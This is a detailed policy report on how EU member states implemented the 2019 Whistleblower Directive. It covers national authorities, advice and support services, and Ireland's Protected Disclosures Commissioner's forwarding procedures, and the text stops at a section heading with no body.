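# National whistleblower authorities in the EU after the 2019 Directive, and how they could handle disclosures about general-purpose AI

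## What the Directive requires and what kinds of authority states set up

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing they learned of through work. An accountant who notices false invoices, or a technician who sees a failed safety test recorded as a pass, often knows of the problem before any regulator does, but risks losing their job by reporting it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires every EU member state to protect whistleblowers and open official channels for their reports. Each state had to pass its own law meeting the Directive's minimum standards by 17 December 2021. Many missed the deadline, but all 27 had passed a law by April 2026, according to *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) by the Whistleblowing Monitor, a website that follows the national legislation. The Monitor considers none of these laws fully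 compliant.

Part of the Directive concerns employers. The rest requires public bodies to receive reports, find out who can act on them, explain the law to frightened whistleblowers and deal with employers who retaliate. The Directive describes these tasks in some detail but leaves states almost entirely free to decide who performs them. Ireland created a Commissioner who mostly passes reports on to other bodies, France gave new duties to its existing rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, and Slovakia set up an office that can stop a dismissal.

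### Whom and what the Directive covers

Under Article 4, the Directive protects people who acquired their information through work, but not a customer who discovers the same facts. Those covered include employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. People who have left the job also qualify, as do applicants who noticed something during recruitment. The protective measures extend to people who help with a report in confidence, colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for.

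Article 2 of the Directive covers breaches of EU law in ten areas, including public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, public health, consumer protection and data protection. It also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of internal market rules, including those on competition, state aid and some corporate tax arrangements. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its own link to the Directive. A formally lawful act can count as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules, and a report may rest on reasonable suspicion about a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. States may extend protection to other areas of national law. The Directive leaves national security to the states and does not change the rules on classified information and legal privilege.

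Few people who find wrongdoing at work know whether the rule in question comes from EU law. NEIWA (2026), the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities, told the European Commission that this uncertainty discourages some reports and delays others. Members of the network reported that the Directive's mandatory list leaves out corruption offences and workers' health and safety, and one member said that most reports reaching the external channel concerned other provisions of national law. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, records the same complaint from many of the people its members met on five country visits. In a state that adopted only the minimum list, the authority's staff must therefore sort EU breaches from national ones before they can tell callers whether the law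 protects them.

### Three ways to report

An internal report goes to the employer. Private employers with 50 or more workers must run a channel for such reports, and so must public bodies, though states may exempt small municipalities. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, give feedback on what it has done or plans to do and why. States must encourage people to report internally first where the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 lets a whistleblower make an external report, to a public authority, without telling the employer first.

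Whistleblowers who go public, through the press or online, must meet more conditions to be protected. Article 15 protects them if they first reported externally and no appropriate action followed within the time limit. It also protects them if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would bring retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because the authority is itself involved.

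Whichever route a person takes, Article 6 protects them only if they had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. A person who makes an honest mistake keeps their protection, and the article does not test their motive. States decide whether to accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous whistleblower whom the employer later identifies has the same protection as anyone else. So does a person who reports to an EU institution or agency instead of a national authority.

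These conditions cause trouble in practice. Many people first mention a problem to their manager, and national authorities disagree about whether that counts as an internal report. NEIWA found that in some states, people who go straight to the police or a prosecutor have no protection. One proposal from within the network would also make protection conditional on the receiving office finding the report sufficiently substantiated. This would understandably appeal to an office with many poorly supported reports, but protection would then depend on an official's later assessment instead of on what the person reasonably believed, so nobody could be sure of it before reporting.

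### The duties that fall on public authorities

Article 11 requires states to designate "competent authorities" to receive external reports and to give them adequate resources, but doesn't define "adequate". Each authority must run an independent and autonomous channel, which under Article 12 means one that keeps reports confidential, restricts access to them and stores them durably. It must accept reports in writing and by voice, and in person if the whistleblower asks. The staff who handle reports need specific training. Any other official who receives a report must keep the identities of those involved secret and pass the report unaltered to the trained staff. Article 13 lists the information the authority must publish on its website, including the conditions for protection and the remedies against retaliation. Article 14 requires a review of procedures at least every three years.

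The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks it not to or doing so would put their identity at risk. It must then follow up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. It must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation, under national procedures. States may let authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches, and repetitive reports that contain nothing new, as long as the authorities give reasons. An authority that receives many reports may deal with the serious ones first, but the deadlines stay the same.

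None of these deadlines requires anyone to finish an investigation. "Follow-up" covers everything from a first check of the allegations to prosecution or closing the file, and Kovanič (2025) points out in *Following-up on Whistleblowing Reports* that the three or six months in Article 11 apply only to feedback. Kovanič, who works for the Slovak office and interviewed nine European authorities, places the feedback at the end of the evaluation stage, when the office has decided what to do next. Criminal and administrative investigations often take far longer, so a whistleblower can receive feedback on time in month three and then wait years for a result.

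Under Article 11(6), an authority that lacks the competence to deal with a reported breach must transmit the report to one that has it, within a reasonable time and in a secure manner, and inform the whistleblower without delay. The article sets no specific deadline, though Ireland, for example, wrote its own deadlines into national law. It also does not oblige the sender to check what happened next. The Directive's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019) expects an authority that refers a report elsewhere to ensure appropriate follow-up there, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. Kovanič finds no direct answer in the text for cases where no designated authority is competent. The report can still go to another public body, but without the whistleblower's name unless the person consents or a legal obligation in an investigation or court case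 requires it.

Article 20 requires states to ensure access to free, comprehensive and independent advice, and to effective assistance from authorities when a whistleblower seeks protection. That assistance may include official certification that the person qualifies for protection, but only where national law provides for it. States must also provide legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, within the limits of existing EU rules. Financial and psychological help is optional. A state may assign all of this support to a single independent authority or an information centre, or divide it among several bodies.

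Articles 19 and 21 protect whistleblowers from retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting and forced psychiatric referrals. A whistleblower who had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause, and no employment contract can waive these rights. The exemption from liability does not cover information obtained through a "self-standing criminal offence", such as breaking into a computer system. Members of NEIWA call the phrase vague, and the network notes that, according to the Commission's July 2024 report, half the member states transposed the provision incorrectly.

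The strongest protection in Article 21 is the reversed burden of proof. Suppose an accountant reports procurement fraud in March and loses her job in May. Under ordinary rules, she might have to prove that her employer dismissed her because of the report, even though the employer holds most of the evidence of motive. Under Article 21(5), she has to establish only that she reported and suffered a detriment. The court or other authority hearing the case must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the employer proves that it was based on duly justified grounds.

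The reversed burden of proof helps a whistleblower win her case eventually, but it does not replace lost income while she waits. Article 21(6) provides for interim relief during proceedings, but "in accordance with national law", and NEIWA describes the lack of effective interim measures, such as a power to suspend a dismissal at once, as a major gap. The network also reports that national courts apply the reversed burden unevenly. This evidence comes from authorities that would like more powers and has to be read with that in mind, but the gap in interim relief is visible in the Directive itself, which sets no deadline for relief and leaves its form to each state.

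### What the Directive leaves open

The Directive's preamble lists the kinds of body a state might choose: courts, sector regulators, central authorities with a general remit, police, anti-corruption agencies and ombudsmen. It allows the authority to investigate reports itself or refer them to another body. Transparency International's *Overview of whistleblowing institutional arrangements* (2021) describes a range from centralised models, in which one authority plays the key role, to decentralised models, in which no authority is responsible for whistleblowing as such.

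The Directive treats six functions differently. Every state must make advice available. Any authority that receives a report it cannot deal with must forward it. Some body must be able to investigate, though it need not be the one that received the report. Certification is optional. Article 23 requires penalties for retaliation but lets each state choose who imposes them. The Directive does not require any authority to have the power to block retaliation before it takes effect; the closest measure it requires is interim relief.

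The fullest survey of these functions is Chovancová and Kovanič's *Who Protects Whistleblowers in Europe?* (2022), which covered 24 authorities. Twenty of them received external reports, but only about half of those could investigate the wrongdoing to any extent. The others forwarded the reports. Seven authorities could officially acknowledge someone as a protected whistleblower. Nine could ask an employer to undo retaliation, mostly through non-binding recommendations, and five could impose sanctions for retaliation. Protection and support was by far the weakest area, even though the authorities' network grew up around a law on protecting whistleblowers.

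Chovancová and Kovanič also found that whether an authority was an anti-corruption agency or an ombudsman did not indicate whether it investigated reports or defended people's rights. The number of external authorities varied too. Lithuania and Croatia had each designated one, while France, Latvia, Portugal and Denmark had designated several, and the number in a single state ranged from six into the hundreds. These findings describe September 2022, when 11 of the countries were still writing their laws, so individual entries are out of date. *NEIWA Whistleblowing Training Guide* (Chovancová, 2025) reports a later survey of 26 NEIWA members, in which 88% received external reports and 54% served as information centres. The median member had the equivalent of only six full-time staff for whistleblowing.

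The table lists ten national bodies. The dates show when each body took on its whistleblowing role, which for older institutions is much later than when they were founded. "Certify" includes any official confirmation of protected status, and "investigate" includes limited powers to investigate. The functions given for Slovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Lithuania come mainly from the 2022 survey.

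| Body | Founding law for the role | Start | Host institution | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland: Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022 | January 2023 | New office, attached to the Ombudsman | Forward; investigate as a last resort |
| Slovakia: Whistleblower Protection Office | Act No. 54/2019 | September 2021 | New, independent | Advise, forward, block retaliation, sanction |
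| France: Défenseur des droits | Laws of December 2016, strengthened in March 2022 | 2016 | Older rights ombudsman | Advise, forward, certify |
| Germany: federal external reporting office | Whistleblower Protection Act 2023 | July 2023 | New unit in the Federal Office of Justice | Advise, investigate, forward |
| Belgium: Federal Ombudsman | Act of 2013 for federal staff; two acts of late 2022 | 2014; private sector 2023 | Older ombudsman | Forward, investigate, certify |
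| Luxembourg: Office for Whistleblowers | Law of 16 May 2023 | 2023 | New office under the Ministry of Justice | Advise |
| Spain: Independent Authority for Whistleblower Protection | Law 2/2023 | September 2025 | New, independent | Advise, forward, investigate, sanction |
| Poland: Commissioner for Human Rights | Act of 14 June 2024 | December 2024 | Older ombudsman | Advise, forward; investigate within its own remit |
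| Netherlands: Whistleblowers Authority | House for Whistleblowers Act | July 2016 | New, independent | Advise, investigate, certify |
| Lithuania: Prosecutor General's Office | Whistleblower protection law of 2017 | January 2019 | Older prosecution service | Investigate, forward, certify, sanction |

Some of these bodies were established independently of the Directive. Slovakia's parliament passed its founding act in January 2019, nine months before the Directive was adopted, although the office did not open until 2021. The Dutch authority is older. *The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority in an international perspective* (Loyens and Vandekerckhove, 2018) compared it with institutions in ten other countries when it had been running for about a year. In France the role dates from 2016, and a 2022 reform enlarged it. Ireland, Luxembourg, Germany and Spain, by contrast, created offices to carry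 out the Directive. Belgium's Federal Ombudsman, which already handled reports from federal staff, took on the private sector as well. Poland had its existing ombudsman receive external reports alongside the public authorities competent in each field.

The new authorities differ in how separate they are from existing bodies. Ireland's Commissioner has a separate statutory function but draws its personnel, IT, finance and legal services from a shared "corporate spine", according to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025*. Germany's office is a unit inside a federal agency. Only the Slovak, Spanish and Dutch bodies in the table are standalone organisations. This gives them their own name and budget but also makes them easier to target, as when the Slovak government tried to abolish its office.

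A single row of the table also does not show everything a state offers. Ireland's Commissioner has few functions listed because other bodies perform the rest. The charity Transparency International Ireland gives advice, and the Workplace Relations Commission hears complaints of retaliation. Belgium has a human rights institute that serves only as an information centre. Judging a national system therefore requires checking whether some body performs each of the six functions, and whether a whistleblower can find that body without a lawyer.

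Use of these authorities has grown in France and Ireland. Complaints from whistleblowers to the French ombudsman rose from about 80 a year between 2017 and 2020 to more than 900 in 2025, according to the Défenseur des droits' *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026). Reports to the Irish Commissioner rose from 262 in 2024 to 411 in 2025, though the Commissioner doubts that the increase reflects much more wrongdoing, because many of the reports are workplace grievances.

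### NEIWA and the Commission's evaluation

Seven organisations led by the Dutch authority founded NEIWA in The Hague in May 2019. NEIWA's *Constitution of the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities* (2024) opens membership to public bodies with a central or pivotal role in whistleblowing, from EU states, candidate countries and the European Free Trade Association. By June 2025, NEIWA (2025) counted 35 authorities in 23 countries. NEIWA's *Rome Declaration* (2023) lists Germany's Federal Office of Justice as a member, and Luxembourg's office joined in April 2024. The network exchanges practice, produces comparative studies and follows national implementation. It states its positions mainly in declarations named after the cities where it meets: Paris in 2019, then Rome, Brussels, Utrecht, Dublin, Barcelona, Valencia and most recently Bratislava.

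Much of what is known about how these authorities compare comes from NEIWA's own studies, most of which the Slovak office wrote. This evidence is limited because it comes from questionnaires and interviews in which authorities describe themselves, and it covers their powers rather than their results. Official statistics don't make up for this. Under Article 27, states submit annual figures on reports, investigations and money recovered only if the figures are available centrally, and NEIWA says that many states send partial data that can't be compared. Chovancová and Kovanič acknowledged in 2022 that some models probably work better than others but that nobody yet knew which, and nothing published since has settled the question.

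Article 27(3) of the Directive gave the Commission until 17 December 2025 to report on how the national laws function and whether the Directive needs amending, in particular to cover workers' health and safety. The Commission's evaluation has overrun that deadline. It formally began in August 2025, and a public questionnaire ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026 (Nowers and Terracol, 2026, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*). The evaluation is due to be completed in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*.

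In its April 2026 submission, NEIWA asked for a wider scope, minimum standards for sanctions, compulsory support, an obligation to accept anonymous reports and proper data collection. Several of its members want the power to suspend retaliation or to go to court for a whistleblower, while others want relief from existing duties, such as the obligation to meet in person anyone who asks. At its meeting in Bratislava on 22 May, NEIWA (2026) took a sharper tone, warning that limited mandates, lack of resources or threats to its members' independence could deter people from coming forward.

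The campaigners Nowers and Terracol welcome a review of the Directive but also see a risk in revising it, because lawmakers who reopen the text could weaken it. The Commission would have to propose any amendment, Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to it, and the 27 member states would then need time to change their laws again. Until then, the authorities work under the 2019 text, with any powers their national parliaments chose to add.

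## Advising people before they report and supporting them afterwards

Before reporting wrongdoing at work, a person has to work out whether the law covers it, whom to tell, which documents to use and how reporting might harm them. The Directive lets each state decide who gives the free advice it requires. Ireland relies mainly on a charity, France on its rights ombudsman, Belgium on a human rights institute, Luxembourg on a small office under a ministry, and Slovakia on the same office that protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Many of the people these bodies advise also need a lawyer, a psychologist or an income later, and far less help of that kind is available.

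### The questions people bring

Many people who want to report wrongdoing have a dispute with their employer that whistleblowing law doesn't cover. Irish law now excludes interpersonal grievances and complaints that affect only the person making them, and workers often can't tell whether their own complaint is excluded. Transparency International Ireland's *Speak Up Report 2025* (2025) reports that 76 education workers called the charity's helpline between 2020 and 2024. The charity classed 31 of them as whistleblowers, and the other 45 had grievances or other employment problems.

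Belgium's Federal Ombudsman found 87% of reports from the private sector inadmissible, according to its activity report for 2024. *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte dans le secteur privé* (Van den Bosch, 2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, says this was mainly because some people had learned of the facts outside work and about a quarter of the reports concerned subjects outside the 14 areas that the law covers. A short conversation before they reported could have spared many of these people a formal refusal, although a lawyer at the hearing put much of the blame on the complexity of the rules.

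Reporting to the wrong recipient can be worse than a refusal, because the person can lose their protection. Irish public servants could once report to a minister on much the same terms as to their employer. Since January 2023 they have had to meet at least one of three conditions: an earlier report received no feedback or proper follow-up, the head of the public body is complicit, or the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. A nurse or clerk who writes to the minister first, as people often do, may therefore have no protection.

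Workers can still fall into legal traps after they report. An Irish worker normally has six months to claim for penalisation, and must choose between the Workplace Relations Commission and the civil courts. In 2020 a civil servant named Hosford complained to the Commission, which dismissed his claims as late without examining their merits. When he then sued, the Court of Appeal held that he had already chosen the Commission. Few people would guess this from reading the Act, and an adviser has to explain it before the worker files a claim.

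A report needs evidence, but collecting it can get the person into trouble. A former compliance officer who exposed bribery at a multinational told the Défenseur des droits that he had gathered thousands of cross-checked documents. Two associations, the Maison des lanceurs d'alerte and Transparency International, helped him write his report to France's financial crime prosecutor. But another French employer punished an official for making enquiries without his superiors' knowledge before he reported. The Défenseur regards that penalty as retaliation, and the courts have yet to rule. French law also excludes medical secrets from whistleblowing, so a doctor can report a danger to patients but must leave out anything covered by medical secrecy.

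Sending more material does not necessarily make a report better. The Irish Protected Disclosures Commissioner asks people to describe the wrongdoing briefly and in their own words, and warns against copying a report to ministers, the police and the press at once. In 2025 the office noticed an increase in very long submissions written with AI, which it has to read within the same statutory deadlines.

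The hardest question for advisers is about risk. Of the whistleblowers who called the Irish helpline between 2020 and 2024, 37.5% said they had suffered penalisation. This figure overstates the danger for whistleblowers in general, because people in trouble are more likely to call a helpline, but they are also the people an adviser will meet. Withholding one's name gives limited protection, because the details of a report can reveal who wrote it. In France, an accused person may also gain access to the criminal case file, including the whistleblower's name, so the Défenseur's staff explain this to people they direct to a prosecutor before those people decide whether to go. Keeping quiet can also be risky. In Ireland, it is a criminal offence to withhold information that could materially help the police investigate certain corruption offences.

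### Who answers them

In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's office encourages people to phone, write or visit before they report. It can explain the procedure, but it does not decide the questions a worried caller most wants answered: whether they count as a worker, whether the facts legally amount to wrongdoing and whether they qualify for protection. The Act requires the responsible government department to provide support for people making disclosures, and the department has designated Transparency International Ireland to do this. In April 2024 the minister told the Irish parliament that a departmental grant supports the charity's free advice (Oireachtas, 2024).

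Transparency International Ireland's Speak Up Helpline has run since May 2011, before the Directive and Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act of 2014, and has helped more than 3,100 people. *The Speak Up Helpline* explains that staff and trained volunteers answer calls on weekdays and take messages through a secure form or the encrypted app Signal. They do not investigate. About three-quarters of clients receive basic information on where to report and what remedies exist, and roughly a tenth go on to a lawyer.

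An increasing share of those referrals go to the Transparency Legal Advice Centre, which the charity founded in 2016. Its solicitors advise on how to disclose and what to do about penalisation, but they do not represent clients in court, so that the centre can advise as many people as possible. It had taken on 161 cases by the end of 2024. That year it offered 45 appointments and took on 23 clients, and the helpline has a waiting list for referrals. The centre, with two solicitors and a coordinator, provides a large part of Ireland's free specialist legal advice. HSE's *Protected Disclosures Resources*, a page from the Irish health service, also directs staff to the general Citizens Information Service and to trade unions, many of which give members free legal advice.

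France gave the job of advising whistleblowers to a public institution, the Défenseur des droits. The Journal officiel's *LOI organique n° 2022-400 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) added informing and advising whistleblowers to the Défenseur's existing task of directing them to the right authority, and created a deputy responsible for supporting them. The Défenseur must direct a person to the external authority competent for the matter. If none is competent, or several are, it chooses the public body best placed to deal with the report.

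Associations still provide much of the advice and support in France. The Maison des lanceurs d'alerte offers legal and psychological support and has received more requests, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. The association's legal manager attributes the increase partly to unions, lawyers and courts knowing the system better. The Défenseur notes that associations and lawyers sometimes interpret the definition of a whistleblower differently, so a person may get different answers from an association and from the Défenseur.

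Belgian law assigns receiving reports and supporting the people who make them to different bodies. The Federal Ombudsman receives reports, passes them to the competent authorities and protects people against retaliation, while the Federal Institute for Human Rights (IFDH, its French initials) informs and supports them. A brochure by IFDH (2024) presents the Institute as the central information point for anyone with questions before reporting. The Institute, which receives no reports itself, has offered legal, psychological and career support since early 2023. A government announcement on news.belgium.be also lists technical help and media training.

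Demand for this support has grown quickly. The Institute arranged 10 support measures through outside partners in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 51 in 2025, and the number of people it supported more than tripled over those years. The numbers are still small for a country of nearly 12 million people. One member of parliament at the hearing complained that the Institute's help was not well enough known or hard to obtain, and asked for whistleblowers to reach it automatically. Belgium's federal structure adds to the difficulty because the regions and language communities have their own rules on support.

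Luxembourg's Office for Whistleblowers (Office des signalements) does little besides advise. It explains which procedure to follow to people who want to report to their employer or a regulator, and it makes recommendations on how the law should work. The regulators, which are separate from the office, investigate the wrongdoing. The office sits under the Ministry of Justice, so its advice is not separate from the government.

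Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office explains the law to people considering a report and can later stop their dismissal, so a caller who runs into trouble doesn't have to start again with a second body. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority also investigates, but a separate department within it gives advice. By law, that department refers whistleblowers, the people assisting them and others affected to organisations that can provide legal or psychosocial support, according to the Dutch legal aid board's rules for a subsidy scheme (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand, 2024).

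### Advice inside the authority or outside it

An authority that handles reports knows its own procedures best and can tell a caller exactly what will happen to a file. But the Défenseur des droits, writing about France's external authorities, argues against having them support the caller as well. Their task is to establish whether an allegation is true, whereas protection requires only reasonable grounds to believe it. An authority may therefore properly close a file as unfounded just when the person who sent it is losing their job and needs help. If it were also responsible for support, it would have to keep helping someone whose case it had closed, in a field far from its expertise.

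The objection applies in part to the Défenseur itself, which is also the external authority for children's rights and for misconduct by the security forces. The Défenseur sees this as an advantage, because police officers who reported colleagues for violence or corruption could bring both the misconduct and their own treatment to one place. That is a fair point for closed professions, where the report and the retaliation come from the same small group, but the conflict remains. A body that both handles reports and supports the people who make them needs different staff for each job, so that a weak allegation doesn't count against the person who made it.

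Confidentiality is a reason to have an outside lawyer give the advice. Once the Irish helpline refers a caller to the legal advice centre, a solicitor-client relationship begins and legal privilege covers what the caller says. A public authority must also keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it may have duties that a private lawyer does not. When the Défenseur considers that Article 40 of the French code of criminal procedure obliges it to send a report to the prosecutor, it sends the report itself. Someone who only wanted to talk through a concern could then lose the choice of whether to involve the criminal justice system. An authority that gives advice should explain any such duty at the start of the call, before the caller names anyone.

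An adviser that is separate from the investigating authority may still depend on other bodies. Transparency International Ireland receives money from three government departments, including the Department of Justice, although complaints about the police are among the most common it hears. It also runs Integrity at Work, a programme that helps member employers, some of them public bodies, to handle disclosures. A caller from one of those employers might reasonably ask whose side the charity is on. The charity's *Speak Up Report* offers some reassurance because it was published with government money yet criticises the government's 2022 law at length, including the new limits on reporting to ministers. Funding is the more practical worry, since the charity says it needs sustained funding to maintain these services and a department could reduce a grant without changing any law.

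Separation also makes the system harder to use. A Belgian whistleblower may deal with the Ombudsman, an inspectorate and the Institute, and has to tell each of them at least part of the story. The Institute has a cooperation protocol with the Ombudsman, but it depends on other bodies for information about reports and would like clearer legal rules on when support begins and ends. Judging by incentives rather than results, the most workable division seems to be for the receiving authority to explain its procedure, as the Irish Commissioner's office does, and for a separate body to advise on personal risk. This works only if the receiving authority reliably refers people to the advisory body and that body has the capacity to help them.

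### Psychological support

The clearest account of how reporting affects people comes from Belgium. Sophie Ancora, who provides psychosocial support at the Institute, told parliament that the length of the procedures causes much of the harm. Cases can last for months or years, with long silences, and some whistleblowers feel held hostage by the procedure. Doctors often diagnose depression or burnout, and some people have reported suicidal thoughts or attempts. In a survey of people the Institute had supported, every respondent reported effects on their health, relationships or finances, and half reported effects in at least three of the five areas surveyed. The survey covered no more than 15 people, all of whom had sought help, so it can't show how common these effects are among whistleblowers in general.

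The Institute refers people to outside clinical psychologists, and can also refer relatives and colleagues who ask. It is setting up discussion groups because several whistleblowers wanted to meet others in their position. It is also preparing material that explains the physical and mental symptoms of stress. Ancora said that learning these symptoms are a normal reaction calms some people. Career coaching usually starts once the person is more stable, and has helped several people return to work. Ancora is the only member of staff who does this work.

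Ireland's equivalent is just as thinly staffed. Transparency International Ireland opened a free psychological service for whistleblowers and their families in 2023 and had referred 45 clients to it by the end of 2024. Six practitioners have supported the service since it began, but only one remained on its panel when the charity published its 2025 report.

### Paying for lawyers and lost income

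Reporting can lead to years of expensive litigation. After a French hospital doctor reported a colleague's disputed medical practice, his employer took nine measures against him, from suspension to removal from his post. He had to bring 22 sets of legal proceedings, and by his own calculation his lawyers cost €140,000. The litigation was still going on eight years after his report.

Since 2022, French law has allowed the external authorities to give whistleblowers psychological support, and temporary financial aid if their situation has seriously deteriorated because of the report. But Parliament created no budget for the financial aid, and none of the 41 authorities has the means to provide either kind of support. The Défenseur's second biennial report found no change from the first. The Défenseur proposes a dedicated fund and legal aid regardless of income, and has asked the government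 to study whether people forced to resign by retaliation could receive unemployment benefit.

A second French measure does work, because the opposing party provides the money. A whistleblower who challenges retaliation, or who is defending a civil or criminal case over the report, can ask the judge to make the opposing party pay an advance. The whistleblower must present facts suggesting that they reported lawfully. The advance can cover legal costs, or living expenses if the report has badly damaged the person's finances, and the judge may decide at any stage that the whistleblower can keep it permanently. In 2025 a labour court granted an advance for the first time. After weighing both parties' finances, it ordered immediate payment of €16,000 towards legal costs.

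That sum would have covered about a ninth of the hospital doctor's bills, but it arrives while the case is still running. Compensation can be far larger but come too late. Also in 2025, another French labour court awarded more than €1 million to a doctor and head of department dismissed for reporting a colleague. The Défenseur attributes the size of the award to his high salary and long service, so a care assistant on a short contract could expect much less. Few whistleblowers have asked for an advance so far, and a lawyer who has never heard of the procedure will not suggest it. An advice service could tell people about it at very little cost.

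Ireland offers free legal advice but, in most employment cases, no legal aid for the hearing. Transparency International Ireland's *How We Can Help* warns that the lawyers its helpline refers people to may charge for their work. The charity wants the state to extend legal aid to whistleblowers and suggests funding it partly from fines for the wrongdoing they uncover. It also wants the Workplace Relations Commission to be able to award legal costs, because even whistleblowers who win there may have to pay a lawyer out of their compensation.

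Belgium goes further. *Support measures*, a page by the intelligence oversight body Comité R, lists legal assistance in civil and criminal proceedings, including cross-border ones, and financial help with their cost. The Institute provides this itself or through specialised lawyers. The Netherlands pays through its legal aid board, whose subsidy scheme covers legal assistance and mediation for whistleblowers. Both countries fund this support through public bodies that already do such work, which avoids the French problem of asking 41 regulators to find the money themselves.

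Slovakia also pays some whistleblowers directly. Under Act No. 54/2019, the office may grant a reward of up to 50 times the monthly minimum wage, but only once the case has reached a stage such as an indictment, and nobody is entitled to one. A reward may encourage people to report and recognises those who do. It helps less when someone loses their salary the month after reporting, or when their honest report leads to no charges.

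## Receiving a report and forwarding it: Ireland's Commissioner

A worker who decides to report to a public authority has to find the right one. Irish regulations list regulators and other office holders, known as prescribed persons, who can receive reports directly, each on stated matters. A bank employee can easily guess that a report about a bank goes to the Central Bank. The treasurer of a sports club, or an official who suspects the managers of a state agency, has no obvious choice. The Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner exists mainly for these cases. It works out who can act on a report and forwards it to them. By law, the Ombudsman is also the Commissioner. Ger Deering currently holds both posts, according to the Office's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2025*.

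### Three routes to the Commissioner

Workers can report to the office directly. Ministers must forward to it, within 10 days, any report they receive from a current or former public servant, without considering the allegations. Prescribed persons also forward reports, or parts of reports, about matters outside their listing.

In its first year, the office received 283 reports, of which 171 came through government departments, 88 directly from workers and 24 from prescribed persons (Duffy, 2024, *Gaps in legislation impacting work of new Protected Disclosures Commission*). By 2025, prescribed persons were sending 61, and ministers and workers sent the rest in similar numbers. Direct reports from workers had therefore roughly doubled in two years.

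The ministerial route works only if staff in a minister's office recognise a report when they open it, but people who write to ministers seldom cite the Act. In 20 cases in 2025, the Commissioner's staff concluded that the writer only wanted to alert the minister to a problem or ask for help, and told the minister's office to treat the letter as ordinary correspondence.

Ministers' handling of reports can also become a political issue. In September 2026, Labour politician Alan Kelly accused former justice minister Helen McEntee of "usurping" the Commissioner's statutory role and depriving a whistleblower of legal protections (Loughlin, 2026, *TD accuses Helen McEntee of depriving whistleblower of legal protections*). McEntee, under pressure after a television documentary about police whistleblowers, replied that she had always followed the legislation (Burne and Clifford, 2026, *Helen McEntee*).

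### Choosing a recipient

The office must acknowledge a report within seven days, with the same exceptions as in the Directive. It has 14 calendar days from receipt to choose a recipient and forward the report. During that time, staff may ask the worker for clarification and ask possible recipients about their powers without revealing the worker's identity.

Under the Act, the Commissioner first looks for a prescribed person whose listed matters cover the report. If there is none, he looks for an "other suitable person", the Act's term for anyone he considers able to follow up the report. If he finds nobody, he must accept the report himself.

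Much of the system's flexibility comes from the middle category. The Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service, is not a prescribed person, yet it received 80 reports from the Commissioner in 2025, more than any other body. Once the Commissioner has chosen a recipient, the recipient must by law acknowledge the report and carry out an initial assessment. Only the Commissioner can use this category. A regulator that receives a misdirected report can send it to another prescribed person or to the Commissioner, but not directly to the Health Service Executive.

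Before forwarding a report, the Commissioner must also consider whether the transfer would create a risk of serious penalisation, or that someone would conceal or destroy evidence. If sending it to the prescribed person would create either risk, he considers other suitable persons, and if none is safe he keeps the report. The word "serious" gives him some discretion. His office weighs lesser risks alongside the recipient's expertise, size and whether it has a working procedure for disclosures.

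This test matters because the best-informed recipient is sometimes the organisation accused in the report. One public servant, unwilling to report by phone or email, met the Commissioner's staff in person and described a badly handled complaint, a refusal to make adjustments for a health condition, and pay problems that the worker regarded as penalisation. The Commissioner sent the report to the head of the organisation concerned, as the person best placed to put things right. The worker had already moved to another public body, which presumably reduced the risk, but someone still employed at the organisation might have found the decision alarming.

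In another case, an employee of a statutory body alleged poor training, risks in its computer systems and bullying by senior managers. The Commissioner sent the allegations about bullying and disability to the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment complaints. Finding a recipient for the remaining allegations was harder, because the head of the body was a prescribed person only for other matters and the report implicated some of the senior managers. The Commissioner chose the chair of the body's audit and risk committee.

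The chair asked the Commissioner not to send the report, saying they had no staff or liability insurance and could do nothing about any wrongdoing they found. The Commissioner sent it anyway, explaining that the chair had to make an initial assessment and could then refer the matter elsewhere for investigation, and the chair accepted. It is hard to see who else could have taken the report, but a "suitable" recipient may evidently be someone who has a legal duty to assess an allegation and almost no means of doing so.

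### How long it can take

A recipient who thinks a report falls outside their remit has seven days to object. They cannot object on the ground that the sender is not a worker or that the facts do not amount to wrongdoing, because those questions belong to the initial assessment. The Commissioner then has 14 days to decide. If he upholds the objection, he must find another recipient within the same 14 days. His decision is final, and the worker has no right to object at any stage.

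| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Office acknowledges the report | 7 days from receipt | Day 7 |
| Office forwards it | 14 days from receipt | Day 14 |
| First recipient objects | 7 days | Day 21 |
| Commissioner decides and finds a second recipient | 14 days | Day 35 |

A report can therefore take 35 days to reach a second recipient without anyone missing a deadline, or 45 days if the worker first wrote to a minister. Both figures assume that the second recipient accepts the report and that the office did not extend the initial 14 days, as it may for complex reports. No one with the power to act begins to assess the allegations until the second recipient has accepted the report.

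### What the office does not do

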